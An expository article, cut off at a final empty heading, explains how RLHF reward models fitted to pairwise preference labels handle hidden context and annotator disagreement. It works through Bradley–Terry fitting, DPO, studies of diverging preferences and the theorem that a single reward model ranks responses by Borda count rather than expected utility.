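# Learning from Pairwise Preferences When People Disagree: Hidden Context and Distributional Preference Learning

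## Pairwise preference labels, reward models and hidden context

Preference learning is a branch of statistics and machine learning that infers how much people value things from the choices they make between them. Chatbot developers use it in training. They show a person two responses to the same prompt and record which one the person prefers. They use many thousands of these records to fit a function that scores responses, then adjust the chatbot until its responses score highly. The function usually gives each response one score, no matter who supplied the records. But people want different things from a chatbot and judge by different criteria, and the function often receives no information about either. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, used the term hidden context for anything that affects a preference label but is not an input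 to the function. They also proposed distributional preference learning, which gives each response a distribution of scores instead of one number.

### Collecting the labels

A pairwise label records which of two responses to the same prompt an annotator preferred. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, take an example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on several language models. When asked who the South African president is, one model answered "Jacob Zuma". The other named Cyril Ramaphosa, added that political positions can change, and advised checking a recent source. The annotator preferred the second answer, but the label alone does not show whether the reason was the correct name, the caution or the fuller wording.

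Developers ask for comparisons because, as Liu and colleagues point out, people often find it much easier to choose between two answers than to write an ideal one. The procedures vary. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) showed people pairs of short video clips of a system's behaviour. They could pick one, call the two equally good, or decline to compare them, and the database excluded the pairs they declined to compare. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model from OpenAI, for which about 40 contractors ranked between four and nine responses at a time, with a ranking of nine yielding 36 pairs.

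For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic had crowdworkers chat with a model and choose between two responses at each turn. Workers could also indicate how strong each preference was. The researchers dropped the comparisons with the weakest preferences and weighted the rest equally, so the remaining labels did not distinguish mild preferences from strong ones.

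### Turning labels into scores

A reward model is a model trained on such labels to score responses; its score is the reward. To fit one, a developer needs an assumption that links scores to choices, and the common one is the Bradley–Terry model. For two responses a and b to the same prompt, with rewards r(a) and r(b), it sets the probability that an annotator prefers a to

$$P(a \succ b) = \frac{e^{r(a)}}{e^{r(a)} + e^{r(b)}} = \sigma\big(r(a) - r(b)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-t}}.$$

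Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. According to *Parameter Estimation for Thurstone Choice Models* (2017), Zermelo introduced the model in 1929, and Bradley and Terry popularised it in the 1950s. The Elo system in chess similarly uses the gap between two players' ratings to estimate the chance that one beats the other.

Fitting means choosing the rewards that make the observed labels as probable as possible. If w denotes the preferred response in a pair and l the other one, the developer minimises the average over all n labels of the negative log-probability:

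$$L = -\frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \sigma\big(r(w_i) - r(l_i)\big).$$

Suppose 100 annotators compare a and b, and 80 of them prefer a. If the rewards are equal, the model predicts an even split, and the average loss is 0.69. With a reward gap of 3 in favour of a, the model predicts that 95% will choose a. Each of the 20 contrary labels has a loss of about 3.05, and the average loss is 0.65. The average loss is lowest, at 0.50, when the gap is log(80/20), or about 1.39, which gives a predicted probability of exactly 80%. For a single pair, the fitted gap is therefore the log-odds of the observed share.

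Adding the same constant to both rewards does not change the formula's result, so pairwise data determine only differences between rewards. Ouyang and colleagues therefore chose a zero point by shifting the scores so that answers written by their contractors averaged zero.

In practice the reward model is a neural network. Developers make it by replacing a language model's last layer with one that outputs a single number. The network takes a prompt and a response as input, and because it uses the same parameters for all responses, it can also score texts that no annotator has seen. In this standard form, the input does not include the annotator's identity.

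### Training a chatbot on the scores

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the procedure that puts the reward model to use. It normally starts from a language model that has already learned to imitate good answers written by people. That model produces responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm, often proximal policy optimization (PPO), raises the probability of responses that score well. If π(y | x) is the probability that the model in training gives response y to prompt x, and π_ref is the same quantity for the starting model, the aim is to maximise, on average over prompts,

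$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\, r(x, y) \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big).$$

The second term is a penalty, weighted by β, on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the new probabilities have moved from the old ones. Without the penalty, the language model could drift towards odd texts that the reward model wrongly scores highly. In an early success for the method, annotators preferred the outputs of a 1.3-billion-parameter version of InstructGPT to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. In 2026, Liu and colleagues still describe this pipeline as the standard two-stage framework, alongside newer variants in which a model supplies the labels or a program checks the answers.

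This objective has an exact solution, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, took as their starting point:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x, y)/\beta},$$

where Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities for prompt x sum to one. The formula shows how much can hang on a modest gap in reward. Take the gap of 1.39 from the 80–20 split. With β = 1, the optimal model multiplies the odds of a against b by four. With β = 0.1 it multiplies them by four to the tenth power, which is about a million. A division of opinion among annotators can thus end up as near-uniform behaviour in the chatbot.

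Direct preference optimization (DPO), the method of Rafailov and colleagues, removes the separate reward model. Solving the formula above for the reward gives

$$r(x, y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

Z(x) is expensive to compute, but it is the same for both responses to a prompt, and the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards, so it cancels. What remains is a loss in terms of the language model's own probabilities:

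$$L_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(w_i \mid x_i)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(w_i \mid x_i)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(l_i \mid x_i)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(l_i \mid x_i)}\right).$$

A developer can minimise the DPO loss directly on the labels, with no reinforcement learning. In tests with models of up to 6 billion parameters, Rafailov and colleagues found that DPO matched or beat PPO at sentiment control, summarisation and single-turn dialogue. But DPO keeps the Bradley–Terry assumption. The language model acts as the reward model, and each label still counts the same regardless of which annotator gave it.

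### A formal definition of hidden context

The Bradley–Terry model assumes that one reward function underlies all the labels and that departures from it are random. Hadfield-Menell (2023) used text summaries as an example in the talk *Preference Learning in Alignment*. When annotators compare summaries, their choices may depend on many things about the annotators that are not in the reward model's input, as well as on how good the summaries are. A developer who fits a reward model to these comparisons assumes that the choices depend only on the quality of the summaries.

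Siththaranjan and colleagues write this down by giving utility a second argument. Let u(a, z) be the utility of response a (strictly, of the prompt and response together) when the hidden variable takes the value z, and let z vary from label to label according to some probability distribution. For any fixed z the choice follows the utilities exactly:

$$O(a, b, z) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } u(a, z) > u(b, z) \\ 1/2 & \text{if } u(a, z) = u(b, z) \\ 0 & \text{if } u(a, z) < u(b, z). \end{cases}$$

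The reward model does not receive z, so the data contain only the average over it:

$$p(a, b) = \mathbb{E}_{z}\, O(a, b, z).$$

Except for ties, all the randomness in the labels now comes from z. If z is the annotator, p(a, b) = 0.8 can mean that 80% of annotators would always choose a and the other 20% would always choose b. The Bradley–Terry formula fits this 0.8 with a gap of 1.39, the same gap it would give if every annotator chose a 80% of the time.

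The same notation gives a natural target for a single score. The expected utility of a response is its utility averaged over the hidden context,

$$\bar{u}(a) = \mathbb{E}_{z}\, u(a, z).$$

This average depends on how much each person gains or loses, whereas p(a, b) depends only on which response each person ranks higher. When z stands for the annotator, the average also requires the substantial assumption that different people's utilities are on a common scale.

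### Four sources of hidden context

Siththaranjan and colleagues name four situations that fit the definition. The simplest is partial observability, in which the annotator knows something that the reward model does not receive. In their example, annotators' preferences might shift with the day of the week or the month of the year, but the reward model receives only the text.

One dataset can also combine several objectives. Bai and colleagues collected separate labels for helpfulness and harmlessness, which often conflict. For example, a full answer to a dangerous request is both helpful and harmful. They found that preference models trained mainly on one criterion did much worse than chance on the other, which means the labels tended to reverse between criteria. When a developer trains one reward model on both sets, the criterion behind each label becomes the hidden z. This can also happen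 when everyone gets the same instructions. Bai and colleagues largely let their crowdworkers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant, so two people with the same task could apply different standards.

The most important case for what follows is a population with diverse preferences, where z is the annotator's identity and u(·, z) is that person's utility function. Annotators do disagree in real data. Ouyang and colleagues report that their contractors agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, and Bai and colleagues found about 63% agreement between Anthropic's researchers and the crowdworkers. Two people labeling at random would agree half the time. These figures do not separate differences in taste from carelessness or hard cases.

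Ouyang and colleagues also split their contractors into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The models predicted the choices of the contractors they were trained on with 72.4% accuracy and those of the left-out group with 69.6%. The small drop suggests that the contractors had much in common. But this is weak evidence about the public at large, because the company had chosen the contractors with a screening test and given them detailed instructions. Ouyang and colleagues themselves describe the result as alignment to a specific group of people, mostly their labelers and researchers.

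The last source is irrational or noisy choice. A person may have a settled view of each response and still misjudge it on a given occasion. To represent this, let z hold a separate random error for every response, drawn from a normal distribution, and let u(a, z) = μ(a) + z(a), where μ(a) is the settled value. The result is the Thurstone model, which dates from 1927 and is also known as Thurstone–Mosteller. In the general form that *Optimal Pairwise Comparison Procedures for Subjective Evaluation* (2025) sets beside Bradley–Terry, the errors on a and b have standard deviations σ_a and σ_b, and

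$$P(a \succ b) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu(a) - \mu(b)}{\sqrt{\sigma_a^2 + \sigma_b^2}}\right),$$

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. If both standard deviations are 1, an 80% preference for a corresponds to a gap of 1.19 between the settled values. Raise the standard deviation of b to 3, leave the gap alone, and the preference for a falls to about 65%. The spread of a response's utility therefore affects the labels, and the mean-and-variance form of distributional preference learning relies on this same formula.

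*Hypothesis Testing for Generalized Thurstone Models* (2025) treats the Bradley–Terry and Thurstone models as special cases of one model with different noise. Normal errors give Thurstone's formula, and errors from a Gumbel distribution, a skewed bell curve, give the logistic one. So the standard reward model already allows for one kind of hidden context, an independent error on each response with the same distribution for all of them. But an annotator's tastes can make the errors correlated, because someone who dislikes long answers will mark down every long answer.

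### The Pell Grant example

Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the problem with an invented case. A company uses RLHF on feedback from its own customers to train an AI assistant that helps US high-school students apply to college. The feedback includes whether customers like to see information about the Pell Grant, an aid programme for students from low-income families. Most customers are too well off to benefit from the grant, so they prefer responses that cover something else. The trained assistant therefore mentions the grant less often. This serves most users slightly better, but poorer students lose information they rely on to work out how to afford college.

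Everyone in this example understands the question and labels carefully, but their answers depend on family income, a hidden variable that is not given to the reward model. Suppose that 80% of the customers are well off, the proportion Siththaranjan and colleagues use for illustration, and that everyone answers according to their own interest. The company's data then show an 80–20 preference for leaving the grant out. They do not show that the 80% gain a little and the 20% lose a great deal, although expected utility would count both amounts. Since the company fitted its reward model to comparisons alone, we need to work out what the model's score measures when it combines labels from both kinds of student.

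## How disagreement between annotators is read as noise or as signal

An 80–20 split like the one in the Pell Grant example could come from two groups with opposite interests, or from people who all lean the same way but waver. Developers read disagreement as noise when they treat the minority's labels as mistakes, and as signal when they treat them as information about people. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026) surveys more than 110 works on disagreement in language annotation and describes a shift from removing disagreement towards modelling it.

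### Two populations with identical labels

Suppose two populations compare the same responses, a and b. In the first, each person prefers a with probability 0.6 each time they make the comparison. In the second, 60% of people always prefer a and 40% always prefer b. If a developer collects one label per person, about 60% of the labels will favour a in either population, however many people take part.

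A second label from a different person does not help the developer tell A from B. In both cases, two people picked at random both choose a with probability 0.6² = 0.36 and both choose b with probability 0.4² = 0.16, so they agree with probability 0.52. The developer has to ask the same person twice. That person's two answers always agree in B, but in A they agree with probability 0.52 if the second answer does not depend on the first.

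The same reasoning covers everything in between. Let q be a person's probability of choosing a, and let it vary across people with mean q̄. Then

$$P(\text{two people agree}) = \bar q^2 + (1-\bar q)^2,$$

$$P(\text{one person agrees with herself}) = \mathbb{E}\big[q^2 + (1-q)^2\big] = \bar q^2 + (1-\bar q)^2 + 2\,\mathrm{Var}(q).$$

Self-agreement exceeds agreement between people by twice the variance of q, so the difference measures how much people differ from one another. In A the variance is zero, so the two rates are equal. In B the variance is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 and agreement between people is 0.52, so self-agreement is 0.52 + 2 × 0.24 = 1.

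A developer who treats population B's labels as noisy concludes that a is the right answer and that 40% of the labels are mistakes. The trained chatbot then gives a to people who would always choose b. Another developer might read the 60% figure as a weak preference for a that everyone shares, but it is only an average, and nobody in B has that preference. A developer who makes the opposite mistake and sees two groups in population A may build a second version of the chatbot for a minority that does not exist.

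### How often annotators disagree

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studied the individual labels from two datasets whose creators had previously published only combined ones. MultiPref has about 10,000 response pairs, each compared by four annotators, who either called a tie or marked their preference as significant or slight. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs, and three to five annotators scored the helpfulness of each response from 1 to 5. Zhang, Wang and colleagues counted a one-point difference between the two responses' scores as a slight preference and anything larger as a significant one.

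They called a pair diverging if annotators disagreed about which response was better, leaving out pairs on which everyone reported a tie or only a slight preference. By this definition, 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 were diverging. In 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs, some annotators significantly preferred one response while others significantly preferred the other. Agreement was low, with a quadratically weighted Cohen's κ of 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2. This statistic is 0 at chance level and 1 for perfect agreement, and it penalises large disagreements more than small ones.

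These figures alone do not refute the view that disagreement is noise. If everyone agreed on every pair but recorded the wrong answer 10% of the time, four labels per pair would still conflict on 34% of pairs. Showing that disagreement is signal requires evidence about why people disagreed.

The figures also come from particular groups of people. MultiPref used 189 annotators from the recruitment platform Prolific, and HelpSteer2 used roughly 1,000 crowdworkers, all in the United States. Both required fluent English, so a worldwide public might well disagree more. But nationality may not be the main source of disagreement. Xu and Jurgens cite research in which people's moral values influenced their judgments of offensiveness more than their geographic or cultural background did. They also report that demographic attributes do not consistently explain disagreement on less socially charged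 tasks, such as judging word similarity.

### Why annotators disagree

Zhang and colleagues read 100 diverging pairs from each dataset and drew up a list of ten causes of disagreement, grouped into four classes. Disagreement over a pair can have several causes, so the columns below add up to more than 100%.

| Class | Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Underspecified prompt | 20% | 22% |
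| Response style | Verbosity | 38% | 44% |
| Response style | Format | 20% | 32% |
| Response style | Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Response style | Complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals | Capabilities | 4% | 4% |
| Refusals | Complying against refusing | 5% | 4% |
| Refusals | One refusal against another | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | False or broken output | 14% | 24% |

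Length was the most common cause of disagreement in both datasets. When asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, one model wrote 356 words and another wrote 53. In one underspecified prompt, a user told the model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server. One response described the server in the first person, and the other displayed a command prompt. Both are sensible readings of the request, and an annotator who did not write it has to guess which one the user meant, so the disagreement reflects missing information as much as differing taste. Disagreements about safety and about which of two refusals was better appeared only in MultiPref, probably because some of its prompts come from Anthropic's harmlessness data.

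To check the scheme, three of the researchers independently coded 50 new pairs from each dataset. When only identical sets of causes counted as matches, Cohen's κ was 0.59 for MultiPref and 0.58 for HelpSteer2. When overlapping sets received partial credit, Krippendorff's α, a similar statistic, was 0.68 for MultiPref and 0.62 for HelpSteer2. The coders agreed well above chance but often differed on details. The percentages are approximate because the samples are small.

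The last row of the table partly supports the noise reading. An annotator may choose a response by mistake after missing a false statement in it, and most people would want to discard that label. But the category also includes annotators who noticed an error and thought it mattered less than others did, so random slips account for an unknown part of the 14% and the 24%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that individual preferences explain most disagreements, and that more than 75% are influenced by factors such as verbosity, complexity or an underspecified prompt.

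The coding does not fully support that conclusion. The researchers inferred a plausible reason for each disagreement, but these reasons do not show that anyone's preference was stable. A person could favour the long answer about necklaces today and the short one next week, as in population A.

### Majority votes and soft labels

Developers who collect several labels per pair commonly reduce them to one by majority vote. The published version of HelpSteer2 left out pairs with high disagreement. Xu and Jurgens point out that majority voting can hide minority perspectives, and that the true experts may be outnumbered on complex tasks.

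Older statistical methods weigh annotators more carefully but still assume that every item has one true label. Xu and Jurgens trace many of these methods to a 1979 model by Dawid and Skene, which estimates each annotator's error rates along with the true labels. Applied to population B, such a model can only treat the 40% as people who make errors, or the 60% if it infers that the minority's answer is the true one.

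The alternative to a majority vote is to keep every label. If three of five annotators preferred a, the best-fitting reward gap is the log-odds of the split, about 0.41. Training on the five labels separately has the same effect as training on one soft label of 0.6, the share of annotators who preferred a. A majority vote discards the two contrary labels, so the loss on that pair keeps falling as the gap grows, and no finite gap minimizes it.

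In practice a reward model shares its parameters across thousands of pairs, and the majority votes on similar pairs will not all go the same way. Majority voting exaggerates the lead of the more popular option, and the exaggeration grows with the number of annotators. If each annotator prefers a with probability 0.6, the majority of five annotators prefers a with probability 0.68, and the majority of 101 with probability 0.98.

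Soft labels avoid this, but a share based on five people is a rough estimate, with a standard error of about 22 percentage points when the true share is 60%. A soft label records the size of the split but not its source, so it is 0.6 in both populations A and B.

### How reward models score contested pairs

Zhang and colleagues tested whether keeping all the labels, instead of combining them, makes reward models less decisive where people disagree. Starting from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open language model, they trained one kind of model with the Bradley–Terry loss and another, a regression model, to predict HelpSteer2's scores from 1 to 5. They trained each kind once on combined labels and once on all labels, then tested the models on 500 unseen pairs from each dataset. They also tested two large published reward models, Skywork and Nemotron, on MultiPref.

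For Bradley–Terry models, including Skywork, decisiveness is the predicted probability that the higher-reward response wins, so 0.5 is complete indecision. For the regression models and Nemotron, it is the difference between the two responses' rewards. Below, "agreed preference" refers to pairs where no annotator rejected the majority's choice, and "agreed tie" refers to pairs that most annotators called a tie.

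| Reward model | Test data | Agreed preference | Agreed tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron (difference) | MultiPref | 7.33 | 3.48 |
| Skywork (probability) | MultiPref | 0.84 | 0.76 |
| Bradley–Terry, combined labels | MultiPref | 0.79 | 0.66 |
| Bradley–Terry, all labels | MultiPref | 0.67 | 0.58 |
| Bradley–Terry, combined labels | HelpSteer2 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| Bradley–Terry, all labels | HelpSteer2 | 0.72 | 0.63 |
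| Regression, combined labels (difference) | HelpSteer2 | 1.57 | 0.86 |
| Regression, all labels (difference) | HelpSteer2 | 0.68 | 0.34 |

Zhang and colleagues argue that a reward model should score contested pairs as ties or give the preferred response a smaller advantage than it does when annotators agree. The regression model trained on combined labels gave an average reward difference of 1.22 on contested pairs. On pairs with significant preferences on both sides, the difference was 1.34, closer to the 1.57 for agreed preferences than to the 0.86 for ties. Zhang and colleagues report that the models generally scored contested pairs much like agreed ones, even after training on all labels. Training on all labels lowered the differences for contested pairs, but also for agreed preferences and ties.

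They also tested whether a small reward difference predicts disagreement. They measured this by the area under the ROC curve, which here is the chance that a contested pair gets a smaller difference than an uncontested one. Guessing would score 0.5. Every model that outputs a single reward score did worse than guessing, with results from 0.40 to 0.49. Models that predict a distribution of rewards did better than the single-score models.

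The models did not learn from these datasets which unseen pairs would divide people. This failure is not inevitable under the Bradley–Terry formula, which can assign a contested pair a probability of 0.55 as easily as 0.95. Even if the models had learned which pairs were contested, a small difference in reward would not show whether people were divided or indifferent.

Language models used in place of human judges have a similar problem. Zhang and colleagues tested a judge with a common prompt on MultiPref. It picked a winner in 73.1% of cases where annotators agreed on the better response, 73.8% where they disagreed, and 42.6% where they agreed on a tie. On HelpSteer2 the rates were 64.6%, 57.3% and 51.9%. When annotators disagreed over whether complying with a request or refusing it was better, the judge chose the compliant response 68% of the time and the refusal 18%. A chatbot that refuses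 whenever some users would want it to will therefore get lower marks from such a judge.

More capable models may not be better at predicting how annotators disagree. Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, had language models predict how annotators would divide on five datasets, including HelpSteer2. Some of the models had learned to reason through reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. On items that heavily divided annotators, these models predicted the split better than comparable models trained with RLHF in only 18% of matched comparisons.

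### Asking the same person twice

Without repeat labels, researchers have to separate carelessness from real division in other ways. Ni and colleagues included an item in their heavily divided set only if at least two annotators disagreed with the majority. This rule removes many isolated slips. If five people agree but each slips 10% of the time, some disagreement appears on 41% of items, and a minority of two appears on only 8%. But the rule does not distinguish population A from population B, because five labels split three to two 58% of the time in both.

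There is little direct evidence on how often people give the same pairwise label twice. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), 87 people compared pairs of answers to their own past ChatGPT queries. One answer in each pair was written with access to personal details about them, and the other without. Ten of them returned after three days and repeated 75 comparisons with their earlier choices hidden. They preferred the same response 68.0% of the time. The rate was 73.9% where they had first called one response much better and 58.6% where they had called it slightly better. The researchers then tested their models only on the strong preferences.

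We would expect a rate of 68% from people who each choose their favoured response 80% of the time, since 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. The sample is tiny, and a change from a preference to "about the same" also lowers the rate. Still, InstructGPT's contractors agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, more often than these ten people agreed with themselves. The tasks differ too much to estimate the variance of q by subtracting one figure from the other, but the figures suggest that a good part of ordinary disagreement could come from people changing their own answers. Xu and Jurgens also cite a 2025 study outside preference data, in which Abercrombie and colleagues found that annotators gave inconsistent responses about 25% of the time across four language tasks.

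Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that developers should check whether labels express preferences at all before deciding how to combine them. They note that widely used datasets rarely include repeat ratings of the same output by the same person. PRISM does, but they are scores out of 100, not pairwise labels. There they found 683 cases where one annotator rated the same or nearly the same exchange more than once. In 136 of these, about 20%, the scores differed by at least 15 points. One annotator gave the same stock greeting scores of 10, 50 and 100.

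They then classified the 44 inconsistent cases in which the exchange was exactly the same. They attributed 25 to people who had no real opinion, 14 to opinions formed on the spot, four to problems such as careless reading, and one to a real but unsettled preference. These proportions describe only the inconsistent answers. The classification also depended on the content of the exchange. The researchers assumed that nobody has a stable opinion about a greeting, so they counted unstable ratings of greetings as no opinion.

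Ghafouri and colleagues also studied PluriHarms, in which people rate how harmful a prompt is. When two prompts had the same meaning but different wording, the same person's ratings differed by more than 15 points in 29% of cases. Less consistent annotators gave harm ratings about 13 points lower on average, and leaving out the most inconsistent ones changed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts. This suggests that averaging over many people does not simply cancel out the inconsistency. But the link between inconsistency and lower ratings could partly be a ceiling effect, because someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent.

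Repeat labels can also be used to check annotators' effort. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) compares checking paid annotators' labels against an expert's with checking them against the annotators' own second labels for the same pairs. Differences between people do not affect the self-check. According to the paper's analysis, it works better than the expert check over a wide range of sample sizes, especially where preferences are close to evenly split. But the self-check relies on conscientious annotators being consistent, so an honest member of population A, who would match her own earlier answer only 52% of the time, could look careless.

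Annotators who answer consistently may still disagree with each other only because they interpret the question differently. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of annotators who take "helpful" to mean informative, emotionally supportive or actionable. If each answered the same way every time, repeat labels would place them in population B, although they might agree if they all applied the same criterion. To detect this, the researchers suggest interviewing annotators about how they understood the criteria, or testing statistically whether the same question works differently across groups. They recommend improving the question if differing interpretations are the cause, and consider personalised models appropriate where people's values really differ.

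## What a single reward model learns from a mixed population

A developer who fits one Bradley–Terry model to many people's labels gets one ranking of responses, even if the people want different things. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that, under idealised conditions, the model ranks responses by Borda count, which here means the average probability that a person prefers a response to another one from the comparison set. This ranking can differ from the ranking by expected utility, and collecting more labels does not shrink the difference.

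Borda count is an old voting rule. Each voter ranks the candidates, and a candidate earns one point for every rival that the voter places lower. Siththaranjan and colleagues use a version scaled to lie between 0 and 1. If a prompt has m possible responses and p(a, b) is the share of labels that favour a over b, then

$$\mathrm{BC}(a) = \frac{1}{m} \sum_{b} p(a, b),$$

where the sum includes a itself, with p(a, a) = 1/2. They also show that Borda count is the only rule awarding points by rank, apart from rescaled versions of it, that a developer could compute from pairwise shares alone. A rule that counts only first places, for example, requires each voter's favourite, and the shares do not contain that.

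### Why the fitted scores follow Borda count

Suppose the developer compares every pair of responses equally often and collects unlimited labels. The Bradley–Terry loss then becomes an average over pairs:

$$L = -\frac{1}{m(m-1)} \sum_{a \neq b} \Big[ p(a,b) \log \sigma\big(r(a) - r(b)\big) + p(b,a) \log \sigma\big(r(b) - r(a)\big) \Big].$$

If r(a) rises slightly, the loss on the pair (a, b) changes in proportion to σ(r(a) − r(b)) − p(a, b), the predicted share minus the observed one. At the minimum these differences must cancel for each response:

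$$\sum_{b \neq a} \sigma\big(r(a) - r(b)\big) = \sum_{b \neq a} p(a, b) \qquad \text{for every } a.$$

If *a* is compared once with each of the other responses, the left side is the number of wins the model predicts for it, and the right side is the number it wins on average. The fit has to match this total for each response, but it does not have to match the result of any single pair.

The ranking follows in two steps. First add 1/2 to both sides, for a comparison of a with itself, so that the right side becomes m · BC(a). Then define

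$$W(t) = \sum_{b} \sigma\big(t - r(b)\big),$$

the number of wins the model would predict for a response with score t against the whole set. The condition now reads W(r(a)) = m · BC(a). W is the same function for every response, and it always increases with t. A response therefore has a higher score than another exactly when it has a higher Borda count.

Sometimes the loss has no minimum, for instance if everyone prefers one response to all the others. Siththaranjan and colleagues fix this by adding a small penalty on the squared scores. The penalty adds a positive multiple of t to W(t), so W(t) still increases and the same proof works. They credit Rajkumar and Agarwal with similar results from 2014, which did not consider hidden context.

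### The conditions behind the theorem

The proof assumes that all pairs are sampled equally, that data is unlimited, and that the model can give each response any score. Under the last two assumptions, a wrong ranking cannot come from a small dataset or a weak network.

Many preference datasets have only two responses per prompt. In that case BC(a) = (1/2 + p(a, b))/2, so a has the higher Borda count exactly when more than half of the labels favour it, and the theorem reduces to majority rule. In the Pell Grant example, a reward model trained on comparisons between an answer with the grant information and one without it learns to score higher whichever answer the well-off majority prefers. With more responses, as in InstructGPT's rankings of four to nine, the size of each majority also matters, because winning a comparison with 90% of the labels adds more to a response's Borda count than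 winning with 60%.

A real reward model applies the same parameters to every prompt, so it cannot set each response's score independently. Its score for a certain kind of answer probably reflects how that kind compared with many alternatives, even if each prompt had only two responses. The theorem does not cover this case. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse reward models under a similar idealisation and caution that finite data and limited capacity can add further errors.

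The theorem also gives only the order of the scores, whereas RLHF uses their sizes too.

### A ranking that no majority supports

One might expect trouble only where the majority prefers the response with lower expected utility, as in the Pell Grant example. Siththaranjan and colleagues constructed a case in which every majority agrees with expected utility and the fitted ranking still does not. It has three responses, and the hidden context splits people into three groups:

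| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility for 60% of people | 10 | 3 | 2 |
| Utility for 30% of people | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Utility for 10% of people | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Expected utility | 6 | 2.8 | 2 |
| Borda count | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.33 |
| Fitted Bradley–Terry score | 1.03 | 1.17 | 0 |

Here 60% of people prefer a to b, 60% prefer a to c, and 90% prefer b to c. If each response's comparison with itself counts as half a win, a has 0.5 + 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.7 wins and b has 0.4 + 0.5 + 0.9 = 1.8. Dividing by three gives Borda counts of 0.57 for a and 0.60 for b, so b ranks first even though its expected utility is less than half of a's.

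The last row comes from solving the win equations with the score of c set to zero. These scores predict that a beats b 46% of the time and beats c 74% of the time. Both predictions are wrong by about 14 percentage points, but they add up to 1.2 wins, as the equations require. The model overstates a's lead over c and wrongly puts a behind b because b beats c so often, even though c is irrelevant to a choice between a and b.

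### Expected utility, ratings and percentiles

The result would be different if people could report their utilities as numbers. A developer could then fit scores by least squares, choosing r(a) to minimise the average of (r(a) − u(a, z))² over the hidden context. The best r(a) is then the expected utility of a. Each response has its own term in the loss, so c doesn't affect how a and b rank. Suppose that, in the Pell Grant example, including the information lowers each well-off customer's utility by 1 and raises each poorer customer's by 10. Least squares would score including it 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2 above leaving it out, whereas a Bradley–Terry fit to the comparisons would score including it 1.39 below.

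Siththaranjan and colleagues give an identity that shows where the two methods part. For a person z, let F_z(x) be the fraction of responses whose utility for that person is below x, counting ties as half. Then

$$\mathrm{BC}(a) = \mathbb{E}_z\big[F_z(u(a,z))\big], \qquad \bar u(a) = \mathbb{E}_z\big[u(a,z)\big].$$

Borda count replaces each person's utility for a response with its percentile among that person's utilities for all the responses, then averages these percentiles over people. The proof swaps the order of two averages. F_z(u(a, z)) is the fraction of responses that person z ranks below a, and averaging it over people is the same as averaging p(a, b) over responses b.

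In the three-response example, a person's first choice has a percentile of 5/6, the second 1/2 and the last 1/6. Response a is first for 60% of people and last for 40%, so its Borda count is 0.6 × 5/6 + 0.4 × 1/6 = 0.57. For the 60%, a is 7 units better than b and b is only 1 unit better than c, but both gaps count the same. If a person's utilities follow a bell curve, F_z is S-shaped, so it shrinks the differences among very high utilities and among very low ones.

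In one case the flattening does not harm the ranking. The residual of a response a is the part of its utility that hidden context contributes, u(a, z) minus the expected utility of a. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that if the residuals are independent and have the same distribution for every response, the fitted scores rank responses by expected utility. The proof also needs the distribution of the difference between two residuals to have no gap around zero, a mild condition that normal and uniform distributions satisfy. If a has a higher expected utility than b, then a wins at least as often as b against any third response, because its utility has the same distribution, shifted upward. It also beats b more than half the time, so a has the higher Borda count.

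Information about the Pell Grant breaks this condition because a student's income greatly affects its value but hardly affects the value of advice on essays. Differences in spread matter even when all the residuals are normal. By Thurstone's formula, a wide spread pulls a response's winning shares towards one half, which lowers the Borda count of a generally good response and raises that of a generally poor one.

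Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the theorem on simulated responses numbered from 0 to 1. Below 0.8, everyone's utility for a response equals its number. From 0.8 up, it is either twice the number or zero, depending on a hidden coin toss. Expected utility therefore equals the number throughout. Borda count rises to 0.9 for responses just below 0.8, drops to 0.45 at 0.8, and rises only to 0.55 at 1. The fitted scores followed Borda count closely, so the response with the highest expected utility was far down the learned ranking because people disagreed about it.

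### Why several Bradley–Terry models do not average into one

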